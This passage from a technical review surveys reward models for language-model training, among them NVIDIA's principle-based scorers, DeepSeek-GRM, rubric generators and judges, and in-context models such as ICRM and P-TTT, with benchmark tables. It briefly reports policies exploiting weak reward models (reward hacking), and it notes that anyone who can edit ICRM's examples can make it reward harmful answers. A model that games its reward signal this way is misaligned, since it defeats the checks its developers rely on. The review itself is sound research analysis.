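NVIDIA's later reward models still use written principles but no longer answer in one token. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a successor that does the same but judges by the user's principles when it receives any. With several principles, it scores the responses on each one before giving an overall verdict, and only the overall scores serve as the training reward.

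The successor is also very large, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives reward hacking as the reason. As policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in their reward models, especially smaller ones. Reasoning reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so NVIDIA made the reward model larger and trained it on more data. An eight-billion-parameter scorer or a single forward pass may save compute, but that matters less if a strong policy learns to fool the reward model.

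The principles can be more specific than the short phrases in *RLBFF*. In an example from NVIDIA (2026), a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One response says that the assistant has no live data, and the other gives the usual range of temperatures. The principle requires the response to state that the assistant lacks real-time data, so the first should win, even though many users might find the second more helpful.

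NVIDIA uses this flexibility between rounds of training. Its developers look for weaknesses in the policy and collect prompts that target them. They can then give the reward model new principles without retraining it. Sun and colleagues did much the same with SALMON's prohibitions.

Comparing two responses in one prompt makes position bias possible again, and the reasoning takes a lot of compute. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a new variant of the Ultra reward model with a penalty on long reasoning, which made policy training substantially faster. NVIDIA also switched from comparing the policy's responses with each other to comparing every response in a group with the same response from Google's Gemma 4 31B.

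The same report replaces the overall verdict with the mean of the criterion scores. The reward model then no longer weights the criteria, but they all count equally.

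## DeepSeek-GRM and rubric generators: models that write their own criteria

SALMON, RewardAnything and NVIDIA's yes/no model all need someone to supply a principle. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that writes its own principles. The model, built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reads a query and one or more responses, writes principles to suit them, critiques the responses, and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. This saves the user work, but the model's own principles then determine what counts as a good answer.

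### Self-written principles before training

Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help models without special training. They had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each example, and kept the principles that led to the correct result. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B then judged with no principles, with principles they wrote themselves, and with the filtered ones.

| Judge | Principles | Difficult chat | Checkable instructions |
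|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Self-written | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Self-written | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles barely helped, except for Gemma's gain on difficult chat. Filtered principles helped in all four cases, but the filter used the correct answers, so the principles it kept may partly reveal those answers.

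### Training DeepSeek-GRM

The training has two stages. In the first, an older DeepSeek model judged each example three times. Liu and colleagues threw out the wrong judgments and any example that the model got right all three times. They also tried telling the model the correct answer beforehand, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques. They trained Gemma-2-27B to imitate the remaining 186,000 judgments, mixed with about a million general instruction examples.

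The second training stage is GRPO on 237,000 examples. DeepSeek-GRM receives +1 if it gives the best response the single highest score, and −1 otherwise. When it scores only one response, the score must match the label exactly to receive +1. The principles receive no separate reward, so the model learns to write whatever principles lead it to the labelled answer.

After training, the principles did help. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks, against 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles.

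### Adding up the votes

A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles on each run, so Liu and colleagues run it several times, shuffle the responses before each run, and add up the scores. Eight runs give totals from 8 to 80, which separate close responses better than a single score out of 10.

Some runs produce poor principles or careless critiques. A second model, the meta reward model, rates each run by how likely its verdict is to be correct, and only the better half counts. Suppose four runs give these scores:

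| Run | Response A | Response B | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | No |

B wins by 28 to 27 over all four runs, but A wins by 16 to 13 over the two that pass the filter.

On the four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one random sample to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. With the filter, it reached 72.0% with eight samples and 72.8% with 32. But DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9% in a single run with no randomness, so 32 samples added only 1.1 points to that, and the filter added another 1.8. Using only the sample that the filter rated highest gave 71.5%, more than the 71.0% from adding up all 32 without the filter. The filter is a scalar reward model, so much of the improvement comes from using an older kind of reward model to check the newer one.

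Liu and colleagues also argue that taking more samples can replace using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with 32 samples, about the same as the 88.4% a 671-billion-parameter version scored with one. But the larger version skipped the GRPO stage and was trained on far fewer judgments, so this comparison understates the benefit of a larger model.

### Against a scalar model with the same base

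Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same Gemma base on the same preference data.

| Model | RewardBench | Crowd preferences | Verifiable correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with filter | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

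DeepSeek-GRM has a higher average score than the scalar model, mostly because of RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. The scalar model scores higher on crowd preferences and correctness, even against 32 filtered runs of DeepSeek-GRM. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of reasoning problems, while a generative model has to work through the problem in words. They also acknowledge that inefficiency limits the use of generative models in large-scale policy training. Running eight samples in parallel adds little delay but takes eight times the computation.

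### A writer and a judge

Later systems split the work between a rubric generator, which reads only the prompt, and a judge, which compares responses using the rubric. The judge can then use the same rubric for every response to a prompt.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues built training data for models that write rubrics. They showed a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asked what separated them. In one example, the user wants the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." One resulting principle is to preserve the original meaning while negating the sentence. They kept a rubric only if the language model picked the preferred response when judging with it. They then fine-tuned one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses with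 them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained the two in alternation. Their system, Rubric-ARM, uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, which first learn from existing examples of rubrics and judgments. Each round of GRPO then has two steps:

1. The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric per prompt. The judge earns a reward for picking the labelled response with that rubric, plus a smaller reward for checking every criterion.
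2. The judge stays fixed. The writer earns 1 if the judge picks the labelled response using its rubric, and 0 otherwise.

Rubric-ARM trains the judge first because an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer a noisy reward. If the judge is right with probability p, the variance of that reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the judge is right half the time and 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time. Reversing the order lowered the average over ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%, though nearly three quarters of the drop came from a single test of precise instruction following.

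The 74.8% compares with 70.1% for the separately trained OpenRubrics pair and 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles. In one example, a user defines war at length and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Two other reward models picked the wrong answer because they focused on armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the response to address thumb wars directly, and its judge picked the right answer.

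Rubric-ARM is also fast for a generative system. It takes 33.5 seconds to process 100 prompts, while a seven-billion-parameter RM-R1 takes 260 seconds. A policy trained with Rubric-ARM averaged 55.4% on instruction-following and preference tests, compared with 52.3% for one trained with RM-R1.

### Better without the rubric

Those comparisons don't show how Rubric-ARM's judge performs alone, but *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

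| Judge | Source of rubric | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM's judge | None | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Rubric-ARM's judge | Rubric-ARM's writer | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM's writer | 51.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 50.6% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Itself | 68.7% | 88.0% |

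Rubric-ARM's judge did better without rubrics from the generator trained to write them for it. The choice of tests could explain why the earlier results looked so good. Xu and colleagues used only the chat categories of RewardBench and two categories of RewardBench 2, precise instruction following and focus. When Qwen3-8B used Rubric-ARM's rubrics, its accuracy rose in those two RewardBench 2 categories, by 9.4 and 3.4 points, and fell in the other three. On safety, it fell from 69.6% to 41.1%. A rubric written from a harmful request probably lists what a full answer should contain, so a refusal fails it.

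Yue and colleagues had a language model classify failed judgments made with Qwen3-8B's own rubrics. The most common problems were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). Telling the judge that its rubric was merely an AI-generated reference did not solve the problem.

Their alternative, Eval-Skill, leaves the judge's weights unchanged and replaces the rubric for each prompt with one reusable document for each subject area. The document describes a procedure for judging and lists principles for particular situations. To make one, a stronger model studies the judge's attempts at 100 labelled cases and drafts five procedures. Principles are then added to the best two and to a merged version, and the version with the highest accuracy on the 100 cases is kept.

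Eval-Skill raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%. The 100 cases used to write the document come from the same benchmark as the test cases, so the document can reflect how that benchmark was labelled. Applying the document for the Focus category to factual questions lowered accuracy by 21 points compared with using no document. On medical conversations from HealthBench, most judges gained little.

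### The same judge with human criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of criteria matters. It uses 1,147 response pairs from existing datasets. The selection favoured prompts with several requirements, pairs whose worse response looks better (for instance, because it is at least 1.5 times as long), and pairs that led judge models into faulty reasoning. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions.

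| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human-written rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 points. The gap would be smaller on ordinary pairs, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead judges. More computation didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

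In one case, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a MongoDB query. The human rubric requires the response to acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric requires particular code libraries and support for all cases. Using the model's rubric, the judge accepts a partial converter that claims to handle everything and rejects an honest answer that explains its limits.

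Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, then nearly closed the gap without human rubrics. They built a bank of criteria from labelled pairs, adding new ones after each round for the pairs that the system still got wrong or only narrowly right. For a new prompt x, a small network picks six criteria, and the system compares responses A and B with

F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ.

Here αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, wᵢ is its general weight, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison on that criterion. A wins if F is positive. These are the results on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge throughout:

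| Source of criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Rubric-ARM's writer | 52.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B itself | 59.0% |
| Learned bank | 82.8% |
| People | 83.1% |

The bank draws on HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. The team removed overlapping text, but the annotators' general preferences may carry over. The bank still trails human criteria on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

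These figures weaken one explanation in *Beyond Rubrics*, that generated rubrics fail mainly because the model writes them without seeing the responses. The annotators hadn't seen the responses either, and the bank's criteria are selected from the prompt alone.

### Criteria that adapt to the responses

Seeing the responses can still help a model write criteria. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) uses an untrained judge and an editable document, called a meta-rubric, that explains how to write rubrics and which failures are unacceptable. The judge lists the differences between two responses, writes weighted criteria about them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then takes the weighted average of the scores.

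A second model improved the meta-rubric by proposing edits and keeping those that raised agreement with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. For specialised subjects, people approve further edits. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the results were:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
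| First draft of the meta-rubric | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Adapting the rubric to the responses adds 4.5 and 6.8 points over writing it from the prompt alone. These ablations don't include the same judge with no rubric, the comparison in which Rubric-ARM did badly. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system scores 75.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with the 57.0% that Yue and colleagues measured for that model alone, though the two papers ran the test differently. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) argues instead that criteria derived from observed responses carry bias, and trains a small model to write criteria from the instruction alone.

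Adaptive criteria can also cause a problem in policy training. Jia and colleagues compare every response in a GRPO group with the same reference response, but the criteria can differ between comparisons. One response might score 0.8 mainly for its tone and another 0.5 mainly for its accuracy, and GRPO would compare the two scores as if they measured the same thing. The policy trained with this system still averaged 71.3 over five tests, against 68.4 for one trained with a scalar reward model, though most of that gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2.

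### Choosing criteria and obeying them

A model that judges by its own criteria has to choose good ones and then follow them. RubricBench gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost at each step. Gemini-3-Flash scored 58.0% with its own rubrics and 85.3% with human ones, so it lost about 27 points by choosing poor criteria. The remaining 15 points of error include pairs whose label is debatable and cases where the judge didn't follow the rubric. In one such case, the judge noted that neither response named a real NFL quarterback, as the rubric required, then picked the response that met more of the other criteria.

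A user who already has a standard needs only the second ability. Suppose a company wants its support assistant to answer in two sentences. A rubric generator might write a criterion requiring every likely cause of the problem, because the annotators behind its training data preferred thorough answers. Training it to predict those annotators better does not bring its criteria closer to the company's. A system trained this way could score 100% on a benchmark and still give the company no way to change the standard it applies.

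Following rubrics more closely can make a judge less accurate if the rubrics are bad. Rubric-ARM's judge lost six points on RewardBench when it used rubrics from its paired generator, probably because it followed bad criteria.

Written criteria do let the company see what standard the model applied. To change it, the company has to be able to supply its own, and the systems differ in how easily they allow this:

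- DeepSeek-GRM's formulation allows for principles from outside, but its training rewards it for writing its own. It does use other information in its prompt. Adding a reference answer raised its accuracy on verifiable questions from 59.8% to 91.6%, though matching an answer is easier than applying a criterion.
- Rubric-ARM's judge takes the rubric as a separate input, so the company can leave out the writer and supply its own rubric.
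- The Open Rubric System keeps its standard in a document that anyone can edit, and the ablation shows that changes to this document affect the verdicts.
- *C2* accepts outside rubrics but can reject them. Its experiments also show that outside rubrics can help a reward model without this option. An eight-billion-parameter model based on Tulu 3 rose from 55.0% to 70.4% on average with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model.

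The best evidence that judges follow the rubrics they are given comes from the untrained judges on RubricBench. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2's own rubric with a human one changed at least 27% of its verdicts, often on pairs where its default preference was wrong. The evidence is weaker for Rubric-ARM's judge, because the rubric and the label were supposed to agree during training, and every pair in Xu and colleagues' ten tests has one fixed answer. Giving the judge the RPR pairs, with each criterion in turn as its rubric, would show whether it reverses its verdict when a user's standard requires it.

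## ICRM and P-TTT: steering a reward model with examples instead of instructions

Some users find a good answer easier to recognise than to describe. They could give the reward model a few labelled preference pairs instead of a written criterion and let it infer the standard. This relies on in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

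Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether examples can steer a reward model. Hong and colleagues introduced variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM), and their scalar model follows examples closely enough to prefer harmful answers when the labels favour them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that models given a user's past choices mostly ignored which response the user had chosen. They propose a different method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT).

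### A score and a confidence

ICRM's input is a list of examples, followed by a new prompt and one response to score. Each example has a prompt, a response marked "chosen" and a response marked "rejected". The input contains no instructions, so the labels are the model's only indication of which standard to apply.

An ordinary scalar model outputs one number. ICRM outputs two, a utility u and a confidence s, and both depend on the examples. For responses 1 and 2, they combine into

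μ = σ(u₁ − u₂)

τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1, with softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ).

The value μ is the Bradley–Terry probability that response 1 is better, and τ measures the model's confidence in that probability. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown probability, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. If μ is 0.8 and τ is 5, the standard deviation is 0.16, so the true probability could easily be 0.65 or 0.95. Raising τ to 50 reduces the standard deviation to 0.06.

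When response 1 is the labelled winner and the input has N examples, the training loss is

loss = −[ψ(μτ) − ψ(τ)] + (λ/N) · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)).

Here ψ is the digamma function, and the difference in brackets is the average log probability that the Beta distribution gives to the labelled choice, so the first term serves the same purpose as the Bradley–Terry loss. The second term is a penalty based on KL, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It pulls the model's Beta distribution towards Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The penalty weakens as the number of examples grows.

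### The best lead is finite

On a single pair, the Bradley–Terry loss always falls when the winner's lead grows, so training can push the scores apart without limit. Hong and colleagues prove that ICRM's loss has one lowest point, at finite values. Up to a constant, the loss equals λ/N times the distance to Beta(1 + N/λ, 1), so the best values are

τ* = 2 + N/λ and μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, N/λ is 80. The optimum is τ* = 82 and μ* = 81/82 ≈ 0.988, which corresponds to a lead of ln 81 ≈ 4.39.

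| Examples | τ* | μ* | Best lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 82 | 0.988 | 4.39 |
| 16 | 162 | 0.994 | 5.08 |

Beta(81, 1) is also the distribution you would get by starting with a uniform prior and seeing response 1 win 80 comparisons out of 80, so each example counts as ten imaginary wins. The formula uses the number of examples but ignores whether they agree, so it gives eight contradictory examples as much weight as eight consistent ones.

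### Matching an ordinary reward model

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM on Skywork's public preference data, starting from versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B that had no instruction training. Each training item came with 1 to 16 examples from the same data. For RM-Bench, they used the Qwen version and took the examples from the same domain as the test question.

| Model | Chat | Safety | Code | Maths | Average |
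|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 1 example | 48.2% | 85.6% | 50.2% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| ICRM, 8 examples | 66.6% | 91.7% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 67.6% |
| ICRM, 64 examples | 70.1% | 95.4% | 55.4% | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 69.3% | 96.0% | 53.2% | 62.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge | 69.2% | 90.9% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% |

With 64 examples, ICRM is about as accurate as an ordinary reward model that needs none. It scores 0.6 points higher, but this is less than the standard deviation of 1.0 point across four random draws of examples. With a single example, accuracy depends heavily on which example is used, and the standard deviation on chat was 12.6 points.

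As a control, Hong and colleagues gave the same examples to ordinary reward models, which did not improve. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that raw user profiles made standard reward models less accurate. But the models in the control had never seen input in this format, so the result shows only that ordinary training alone doesn't teach a model to use examples. RM-Bench also has a fixed right answer for each pair, so ICRM could have improved on it without using the labels.

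### Reversed labels

Hong and colleagues ran a better test by reversing the labels, both in the examples and in the answers counted as correct. They used SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, and HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. As the number of examples grew, ICRM's accuracy on the reversed versions rose to as much as 89%.

On a balanced reversal test like this one, a model that ignored the labels would average 50% across the original and reversed versions. ICRM's accuracy rose on both versions as it received more examples.

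CARM, the scalar model that Pitis and colleagues trained on written criteria, got less than halfway to a full reversal on Chatbot Arena when told to prefer poor answers. ICRM's task is easier in one respect, because every SafeRLHF example contrasts a harmful response with a safe one, as does the test pair. ICRM's result also means that anyone who can edit the examples can make the model reward harmful answers.

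### Following a mixture

Hong and colleagues also tested calibration, meaning whether ICRM's verdicts shift in proportion to the examples. They swapped the labels on a fraction of the examples, from none to all in steps of 10%, and counted how often the model's verdicts on new pairs matched the swapped standard. If 30% of the labels are swapped, 30% of the verdicts should match it. The examples came from SafeRLHF and the test pairs from a game about moral dilemmas, so the model had to apply the standard to a different kind of question.

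The average gap between the two fractions was 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. A prompted Qwen3-4B judge had a larger gap at every number of examples tested.

A small gap isn't always what a user wants. If someone has one consistent standard but mislabels 30% of the examples, the scorer should side with the majority on every pair. A scorer that did this at every level would have a gap of 0.18. A scorer with perfect probabilities would have the same gap, because the test counts verdicts, and the scorer never picks an option it gives a 30% probability. The measure makes more sense when the examples come from several people and each person's standard should decide a proportional share of the verdicts.

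The ablation is more informative. It uses pairs from SafeRLHF and trains the same Qwen3-4B base separately with each of four losses, always with examples in the input. The figures are calibration gaps, so lower is better.

| Training loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
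| ICRM with the λ/N penalty | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A scorer that matched the swapped standard half the time, regardless of the labels, would have a gap of 0.27. The Bradley–Terry model did barely better, even though its training included examples. Adding the Beta distribution didn't help either, so the improvement came from the penalty.

The theorem explains why the penalty keeps scores moderate, but not why it makes the model use the examples' labels. One possibility is that general quality predicts most of the training labels, so an unpenalised model keeps widening the score gap between better and worse responses until no set of examples can reverse it. The penalty keeps the gap moderate, so the examples might still reverse it.

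### ICRM as a reward for maths

ICRM has to score one response at a time when it is used to train a policy. For this, Hong and colleagues used R = softplus(s) × u, which they call a heuristic. Training fixes only the differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility can change which response scores higher without changing the training loss. Suppose response A has u = 1 and softplus(s) = 2, and response B has u = 1.5 and softplus(s) = 1. A scores 2 and B scores 1.5. If we subtract 2 from both utilities, A scores −2 and B scores −0.5, so B now ranks higher.

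The formula still worked in practice. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on maths problems, using ICRM as the reward model and giving it eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to other problems. The policy's accuracy on the 500 MATH500 problems rose from 37.2% to 53.8%. It reached 51.4% when the reward came from Skywork's eight-billion-parameter reward model instead, and 50.4% when it came from a program that checked the final answer.

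The lead over Skywork's model is only 12 problems, and a version of ICRM with a stronger penalty (λ = 0.5) reached 50.2%. The experiment also lacks a run with swapped labels or unrelated examples, so it doesn't show how much the eight pairs contributed.

### Personalised reward models

ICRM's examples share one standard, such as safety, whereas a personalised reward model has to infer an individual user's standard, usually from a short history of choices. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several designs. PAL, PReF and LoRe share a set of reward functions or prototypes across users and fit a short list of numbers for each user. VPL compresses the user's labelled pairs into an embedding. SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from the pairs and puts it in a judge's prompt. The simplest design puts the pairs themselves in the reward model's input, as ICRM does.

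Wang and colleagues tested that simple design with two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and four examples per simulated user. In the UF-P-2 dataset, one user prefers whichever response was already rated more helpful, and the other prefers whichever was rated more honest. UF-P-4 adds a user who cares about how well a response follows instructions and another who cares about how truthful it is. In PersonalLLM, each user is a different weighted mix of ten reward models.

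### The label-flip test

Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of a user's examples without changing the text. They included only swaps that reversed the right answer for every simulated user who fitted the new labels, and only cases that the model had originally got right. A model that used the labels properly should have changed its prediction every time, but the models kept their original prediction in 85.95% of cases.

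On UF-P-2, adding examples raised Qwen's accuracy on its own training data from 48.44% to 97.06%, and Llama's from 49.55% to 99.81%, so both models were using the examples. But on new prompts, Qwen scored only 53.33% and Llama 51.88%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut based on the content of the examples, such as which questions the user had asked before. Their data may have made this easy, because they drew each set of four examples from a pool of 100 pairs. That allows 3.9 million combinations, so nearly every training item has its own. A model could memorise the right answer for each combination without using the labels, but this would not help on new prompts.

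A model with 53% test accuracy gets most of its right answers by luck, so the 85.95% on the flip test partly measures how stable its guesses are. The results show that these small models failed to learn the task, but not that personalised reward models in general can't use labels.

Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. With the instruction in both training and testing, the share of predictions that Qwen changed rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on UF-P-4.

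### Writing preferences into the weights

P-TTT turns the labels into a change in the model's weights, so the model no longer has to interpret them as text. It does this in every sixth layer, where one of the existing weight matrices, W, serves as "fast weights" that change for each user. The model reads the two responses in an example separately and records its internal activations at the last token of each, k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one. It then makes the update

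W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where η is a step size and v is a direction based on the weights of the final scoring layer. The formula is explicit, so the update needs only a forward pass and no backpropagation.

In a simplified model with one such layer, the examples change a new response's score in proportion to

Σ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k,

where k is the new response's activation. The score rises if the response resembles the ones the user chose and falls if it resembles the ones the user rejected. Suppose activations have just two parts, detail and caution. The user chose a response with (1, 3) over one with (3, 1), a difference of (−2, 2). A new response A with (1, 2) gets −2 + 4 = 2, and B with (2, 1) gets −4 + 2 = −2, so the example adds 4 to A's lead. If the labels are swapped, it subtracts 4.

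Whether swapping the labels changes the verdict depends on A's lead before the examples. If A started 1 ahead, it ends 5 ahead with the original labels and 3 behind with the swapped ones. If A started 6 ahead, it wins either way. This helps explain why P-TTT changed its prediction in 77.81% of cases rather than all of them.

| Method (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
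| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 49.88% | 58.35% | 48.83% |
| Examples in the input | 53.33% | 60.46% | 51.05% |
| MRM | 69.55% | 59.40% | 58.23% |
| P-TTT | 75.40% | 64.00% | 61.27% |

MRM fine-tunes a small set of weights for each user. P-TTT's largest gain over the best competing method is 5.85 points, on UF-P-2, and its average gain over both models and all three datasets is 3.94 points. The accuracy is better evidence than the flip rate, because the formula almost guarantees that swapping the labels will reverse the effect.

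The best result comes from the easiest dataset, UF-P-2, which has the same two users in training and testing, so the model only has to distinguish between them. PersonalLLM is closer to real use because half of its test items come from 20 users who weren't in the training data. P-TTT gets 61.27% on the full PersonalLLM test set.

Once P-TTT has updated the weights, it can drop the examples from the input. Without them, it runs 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as it does with them, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user. Keeping the examples changed accuracy by less than half a point.

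A more accurate reward model may not lead to better responses, though. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that personalised reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to responses of almost identical quality. When the model writing the responses had at least three billion parameters, putting examples in its prompt worked better than every method guided by a reward model.

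### Adding up examples loses the strength of a preference

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that one kind of in-context reward model can mispredict a new user's preferences even with unlimited examples. The model has a single simplified attention layer and predicts from a sum of differences between chosen and rejected responses, much like P-TTT's.

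A sum of labels understates strong preferences. Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, and the two responses in each example differ by one unit in only one of these qualities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user picks the more accurate response 98% of the time and the briefer one 73% of the time. Wins minus losses average 0.96 for accuracy and 0.46 for brevity, so accuracy seems to matter about twice as much instead of four times as much. If a new response A is one unit more accurate and B is three units briefer, the user prefers A by 4 to 3, but the sum is higher for B, by 1.39 to 0.96. Rescaling the two averages could correct this for one user, but the same rescaling would be wrong for a user with the opposite weights.

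Sun and colleagues conclude that labels alone aren't enough and propose adding response times, since people decide faster when they have a strong preference. Their proof supports only the weaker conclusion that the model loses information when it adds up the labels and applies a fixed rescaling. Given enough examples, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would recover the weights from the 98% and the 73%. With only four examples, though, no method could tell 98% from 73%.

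### Why the two papers differ

| | ICRM | The in-context models in the P-TTT study |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 to 4 billion parameters | 0.5 to 1 billion |
| Starting model | No instruction training | Instruction-trained |
| Examples when tested | Up to 64 | 4 |
| Labels in training | As in the original data | Depend on the user |
| Standard to infer | One shared contrast, such as safety | An individual's priorities |
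| Loss | Includes a penalty on confidence | Bradley–Terry |

The training labels should have helped the models in the P-TTT study, because the right answer depended on the user, as it did on the criterion in CARM's training. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, describe no label swapping in training, yet ICRM learned to follow swapped labels. Varying labels seem to help only if the model finds it easier to read them than to memorise the answers.

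Language models have previously learned to follow reversed labels without seeing any in training. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training that made models treat labels as arbitrary symbols and learn their meaning from the examples. Instruction training had weakened the models' ability to follow reversed labels, and symbol tuning restored it. ICRM's starting models had not been through instruction training, so it had not weakened this ability in them.

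Model size probably matters too. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that the ability to follow flipped labels emerges as models grow. Even eight billion parameters may not be enough without special training. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews with the positive and negative labels swapped. The model followed the swapped labels on about 52% of new reviews, which is close to chance, so the examples cancelled its usual judgement without reversing it.

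The standard was also easier to infer in ICRM's reversal tests on SafeRLHF, because dozens of pairs all contrasted a harmful answer with a safe one. Four pairs from a user who values honesty over helpfulness are much weaker evidence of that user's standard, since the responses also differ in many other ways.

But size and the clearer standard can't be the whole explanation, because the Bradley–Terry model in Hong and colleagues' ablation had both advantages and still barely responded to the labels. The two papers agree that adding examples to the input and training with the ordinary loss isn't enough. Hong and colleagues overcame this by penalizing confidence, and Wang and colleagues by changing the weights directly. Training a model with ICRM's loss on the UF-P-2 data would show whether the penalty also works for individual users.

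Fine-tuning with a different set-up might also work. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* found that off-the-shelf language models were poor at inferring preferences from past feedback, and that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved after fine-tuning. It calls such training "almost necessary".

### Examples or a written criterion

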